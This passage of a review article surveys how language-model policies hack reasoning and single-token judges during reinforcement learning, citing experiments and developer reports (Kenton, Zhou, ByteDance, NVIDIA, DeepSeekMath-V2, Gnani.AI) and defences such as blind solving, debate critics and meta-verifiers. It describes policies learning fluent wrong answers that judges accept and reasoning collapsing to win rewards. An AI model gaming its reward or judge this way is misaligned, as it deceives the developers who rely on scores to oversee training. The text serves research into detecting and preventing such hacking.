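Judges with higher initial ranking accuracy tended to be hacked less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairs. Within each model family, the larger judge was also hacked less deeply. Size mattered less between families, since the depth of hacking ranged from 37% to 85% among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82. A judge that wrote out the addition would probably have noticed the error, but Wang did not test any judges that reason.

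The study is small, with two to four runs per pair, one kind of problem and policies far weaker than current ones. It shows that within a few dozen steps, policies can learn to exploit judges that answer in a single token, and that they can do so without producing unusual-looking text. But it can't separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the difference in ability between judge and policy. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance went against the idea that this difference determines how quickly hacking develops. In one, the pair whose judge had the larger advantage over its policy reached deep hacking 3.5 times sooner. However, the correlations for the two explanations overlap too much to decide between them with only 12 pairs.

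### Evidence that reasoning delays hacking

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights fixed. It reasoned about each solution and voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

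The policy still hacked the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward continued to rise, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so the policy's solutions were evidently leading it to check less.

When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's chain of thought and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked the judge sooner. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning delays hacking without preventing it, though the word limit may account for part of the effect. Liu and colleagues' results with their smallest judges support the same conclusion.

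Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the opposite for a narrower task, in which a verifier compares a final answer with a known correct one. They checked answers with a rule-based program first and used a language model only for those the program rejected. When that model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. The verifier recognised 49% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, and 62% after it was trained. But the policy then learned to produce wrong answers that the trained verifier accepted, and it averaged only 55.6%.

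Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on inputs designed to mislead them. All the verifiers that wrote a chain of thought were easy to mislead, while those that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. A training run that used a direct verifier for the reward showed no hacking. Comparing two short answers needs little reasoning, and a written rationale may give misleading text more opportunities to influence the verdict. The delay that Kenton and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the judge's task requiring substantial reasoning.

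### When the judge solves the problem first

Zhou's experiments suggest that one kind of reasoning can prevent hacking, at least on problems with exact answers. Zhou told a Qwen3-4B model to answer GSM8K problems without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The model then judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

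Zhou then tested different ways of judging the wrong answers that this training had produced.

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Assesses the answer it is shown | 91% |
| Three models from different families must all accept | 55% |
| Is told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure | 72% |
| Writes its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

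Telling the judge to recompute the answer had little effect because it had already read the proposed answer and tended to reproduce it. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before comparing the two removed almost all the errors, even with the proposed answer still visible. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in GPT-4.

The explanation has a simple mathematical form. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an identical answer, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. With $c$ as the judge's own accuracy on those problems,

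$$f \le 1-c.$$

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, however persuasive they are. Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat in these short runs, so protecting the reward was not enough to improve the policy.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first protects against exploitation only when the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made an 8-billion-parameter judge less exploitable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly more exploitable, because the smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out open-ended tasks. Generative reward models are most needed for those tasks, but no experiment described here shows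 that reasoning prevents reward hacking on them.

### Changing the judge's situation instead

Other methods protect the judge without relying on its own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge votes. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward.

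Without a word limit, however, the critic learned to win almost every argument by writing more, because the judge favoured longer text. The method also took more training steps, and half of each batch went to training the critic.

Another option is to keep retraining the judge. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a judge alongside the policy to tell the policy's answers from a set of good ones. The policy's reward was the probability the judge gave that its answer came from the good set. The judge gave its verdict in one token, without reasoning. Even so, with a large enough judge and enough training, the policies matched ones trained with an exact checker on multiplication, arithmetic puzzles in code and a chemistry task.

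This result weakens the case for reasoning as the main defence. A fixed judge has to withstand every strategy the policy finds, whereas Bou and colleagues' judge could learn to recognise a strategy once the policy started using it. But their method needs a collection of good answers, which Liu and colleagues' judges did not need during policy training. The two approaches could be combined, since a reasoning judge could also be retrained.

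### Hacking that is harder to see

A judge's reasoning may also change which exploits the policy learns. If the reasoning catches crude tricks, the policy keeps only the tricks that the judge misses, and these may deceive other judges as well. That would fit Liu and colleagues' results, in which only the policies trained on strong reasoning judges achieved lasting high scores from the reference judge.

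The policy's own reasoning may have a similar effect. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that policies without a chain of thought exploited surface features of the reward, while policies that thought first exploited subtler ones.

Training statistics can also hide the problem. In Wang's experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 pairs, which a developer could mistake for learning. In the four pairs that Wang examined further, most of the rise came from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently. Its accuracy when it always chose the most probable token hardly changed.

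A second language model may not catch wrong answers that fool the judge used in training. Zhou trained a policy on a 4-billion-parameter judge's scores and had other judges, not used in the training, assess its answers. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family as the training judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. For Gemma-3-12B, from a different family, the share rose from 76% to 92%. Using three judges together as the reward did not help either, because the policy learned to produce wrong answers that all three accepted.

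## What developers report from their own training runs

Companies that train large models need reward models that can score hundreds of thousands of answers at an acceptable cost. Developers still use a program to check answers where one can do so. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes scoring code by running tests and object tracking in video with a fixed formula. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check answers in mathematics and science, and a specially trained generative reward model to judge chat.

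### Comparing answers with a reference

A program with a reference answer can still fail to recognise a correct answer, because the same number may be written as 2¹⁹ or 524288. The Chinese company ByteDance built two verifiers that read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decide whether the two answers are equivalent. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) compares them. Seed-Verifier follows written principles and outputs "YES" or "NO". Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons in detail first, and ByteDance trained it on verification alongside other mathematical tasks.

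During training, Seed-Verifier was right more than 98% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%. On 456 hand-labelled cases, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, which is about 79 errors and 3 errors. ByteDance chose those cases because Seed-Verifier gave unstable verdicts on them, so the gap of almost 17 points applies only to the hardest cases. On ordinary answers the gap was at most two points, though even a gap that small can matter once a policy trains against the verifier.

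ByteDance also reports that the reasoning made reward hacking harder, but gives no measurement. Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they attacked such verifiers with deceptive inputs. ByteDance measured accuracy on ambiguous answers instead, so both results may be right. ByteDance concedes that the reasoning uses a lot of GPU time, but considers the accuracy worth it.

For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, ByteDance used a judge that needs less compute. It compares two answers, and the probability of "YES" or "NO" serves as the reward. ByteDance's description doesn't mention the judge writing a rationale. ByteDance found that training was more stable with this judge than with a conventional reward model, especially when open-ended and checkable tasks were mixed, and suggests this is because the judge gives fewer extreme scores. If so, the benefit came from comparing answers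 and bounding the score, not from reasoning.

### Judging chat

NVIDIA's reports show a move from scalar to reasoning judges. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72-billion-parameter scalar model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to judge a policy about an eighth of its size. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training. NVIDIA justifies the choice by citing earlier papers in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, which should reduce reward hacking.

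*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same kind of judge, which reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers of good quality, because the policy's answers would otherwise have quickly grown longer.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA reports that larger policies exploit the reward model more, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Using judges that reason helped, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA responded by building a new judge from the Ultra model and training it on more data. NVIDIA's experience fits the experiments in which reasoning delayed reward hacking without preventing it, and in which better judges were harder to exploit.

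The Ultra judge can also follow principles supplied in its prompt. After each round of training, NVIDIA tested the policy for weaknesses and collected data targeting them. It could then change the principles without retraining the judge. A scalar model that has learned one fixed notion of quality lacks this flexibility, and benchmark accuracy does not measure it.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and dropped scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no figures for the judge and does not say how long the judge reasons. The design is a change from DeepSeek-GRM, which trailed a scalar model on correctness a year earlier.

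Using one model as both policy and judge is risky because it may fail to detect its own mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues' mathematics model collapsed when its only reward was agreement with itself. DeepSeek's rubrics and annotations provide outside information that Shafayat's model lacked, which may be enough to prevent a similar collapse.

The judge is sometimes less capable than the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, using a reasoning judge with only 8 billion. The developers trained the judge on preference data and then froze it. When a reference answer exists, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

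### Keeping the judge affordable

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading workload in a research experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, not in the training of a commercial model. Each training step used 64 questions with 32 answers each, so the judge had to grade 2,048 answers against a rubric. The grading calls took up most of the training time, even with 32 running in parallel.

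Pairwise judging multiplies the work unless developers limit the comparisons. The table shows how many each method needs for 16 answers to one prompt.

| Method | Comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer with every other | 120 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
| Each answer with its neighbours in a ring | 16 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Each answer with one fixed answer | 16 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

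In a ring, an answer's reward depends partly on which neighbours it gets. Comparing every answer with the same fixed answer removes that element of chance, but the comparison becomes less informative once the policy's answers are preferred almost every time. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA took the fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B.

NVIDIA also retrained the Ultra judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning. This change and a technique for predicting several tokens at once made training substantially faster. NVIDIA does not report whether the shorter reasoning made the judge less accurate.

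In the same report, NVIDIA replaced the judge's overall score with the average of its scores on separate rubrics. The report doesn't explain why, but Bhattarai and colleagues offer a possible reason. If the random errors in the criteria's scores are independent, averaging the scores reduces the error as voting does, but within a single judgement. The errors are probably not independent, though, since Xiong and colleagues' judges gave more similar verdicts when they assessed all the criteria in one response.

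### A model that judges and revises its own proofs

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, and a correct final answer may follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read whole proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0.

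The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. At first its reward depended only on whether its output had the right format and how close $s'$ was to the expert's score $s$. It could therefore earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. For a correctly formatted output, the verifier's reward became

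$$(1-|s'-s|)\times m,$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that merely appeal to it.

The researchers then trained the model to write proofs with the verifier as its reward model. Before this training, when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found errors. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too. If $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the prover's own score and $m$ the grade for the self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

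$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the prover says the proof fails, and nothing if the prover calls it perfect. A proof that deserves 0.5 receives up to 0.62 if the prover rates it accurately, and at most 0.50 if the prover calls it perfect. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix as many errors as possible before answering.

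As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot and the verifier needed new training examples. To label a proof, the verifier wrote several analyses. Whenever one reported a problem, the meta-verifier judged several times whether the report was valid, and the majority judgment stood. The proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave, provided enough analyses with that score were upheld. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

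Unlike majority voting, the procedure can catch an error that only one analysis finds. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error. A majority vote would almost always miss it, but at least one of 64 independent analyses would find it 99.9% of the time. The reports need checking, however, because if each analysis of a correct proof has a 2% chance of reporting a nonexistent error, 73% of correct proofs would receive at least one false report.

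The finished model can revise its own proofs. It writes a proof with a self-assessment, reads both, and tries again until it gives itself full marks or reaches the limit on attempts. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. However, the model's own verifier scored the proofs, and Shao and colleagues do not compare revision with using the same compute to write new proofs. Still, the result suggests that self-revision can work after a model has learned to assess itself.

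They used far more compute for the hardest problems. The model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported problems, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. This produced 512 new proofs per round. If each new proof also received 64 analyses, one round required 32,768 analyses. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

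Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This is the strongest evidence from developers that a reasoning judge combined with heavy test-time compute can produce results that experts accept. But every judgement included written reasoning, so the experiment does not show what a judge without it would have achieved.

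NVIDIA has since reused the method. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write proofs, verifications and meta-verifications for 5,751 problems, and trained its own model on about 83,000 of these texts.

### What one judge improved and damaged

The October 2026 report *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes side effects in unusual detail. Its developer, Gnani.AI, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages, then trained an experimental version on a judge's scores. The judge, which is based on a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, reasons about two answers, scores both and must rank one above the other. It reached 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. Nobody has tested the judge against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages.

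Gnani.AI later repaired some of the damage through distillation, training the new model to match its predecessor's probabilities for each next token. The table shows changes in percentage points, except for translation, which uses its own scale.

| Ability | Change after training on the judge | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +13.2 | Kept about three quarters of the gain |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 | Kept all of the gain |
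| Graduate-level science | +5.8 | Kept a third of the gain |
| Mathematics | +2.7 | Kept about three quarters of the gain |
| Quoting an answer from a passage | −24 to −38 | Recovered 74–99% of the loss |
| Translation | −17 | Back to about the starting level |

On most tests, the trained model also produced fewer empty or unfinished outputs, which may account for part of the gains.

The large loss on quoting is mostly because the new model put the requested words in a sentence, while the earlier model returned only the words. The test measures overlap with the reference, so a correct two-word answer with ten extra words scores about 0.29 instead of 1. The loss in translation was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the new model used the right script 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead.

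Controlling reasoning length went worse. The judge had access only to the policy's final answers, not its hidden reasoning. When the length of that reasoning began to drift, the developers added a reward for the shortest reasoning. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, and the judge's scores rose. A reward for staying near a target length still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the policy's score on the AIME mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The developers kept a version that penalises only reasoning over a generous limit.

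They also tried to protect other abilities by having a program mark 30% of the training prompts right or wrong. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training learns only from differences between them. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all 16 answers get the same mark with probability

$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}.$$

The chance that every attempt in a group gets the same mark is 44% for a problem the model solves 95% of the time, but practically zero for one it solves half the time. The training program discarded 35–49% of the groups marked right or wrong. It discarded none of the groups ranked by the judge, because the forced ranking always produced a difference between attempts. The judge's share of the training therefore rose from 70% to about 80%, and the developers stopped the run after 30 steps.

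A scalar judge, which does not reason, could have caused the same damage. If it were given only the same final answers, it would also have been unable to score the hidden reasoning, and it might also have scored full sentences higher. Gnani.AI did not train a policy on a scalar judge for comparison. The case shows that training on an accurate judge can harm abilities that the judge's score leaves out.

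### Why training reports rarely isolate the reasoning

Developers usually change several things at once. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and so cannot show what each one adds. It trains the same model on five datasets separately and compares each result with the starting model. A similar test for judges would be to train two policies on the same prompts, using judges that differ only in whether they reason. ByteDance compared the accuracy of its verifiers but did not report how well policies trained with each one performed. Accuracy is not a safe substitute for measuring policy performance, since Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate reasoning judges usually produced weaker policies.

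Adoption shows that reasoning judges are workable and affordable for companies with large computing budgets. It is weaker evidence that they are better, because developers also follow one another. NVIDIA cited earlier papers to justify its choice, then kept that choice for several later models.

Companies also have little reason to publish failed runs. The collapse of hidden reasoning is public knowledge because Gnani.AI chose to describe an experiment it never released. A company that tried a reasoning judge, found it too slow or too easy to exploit, and went back to a scalar model might never mention it.
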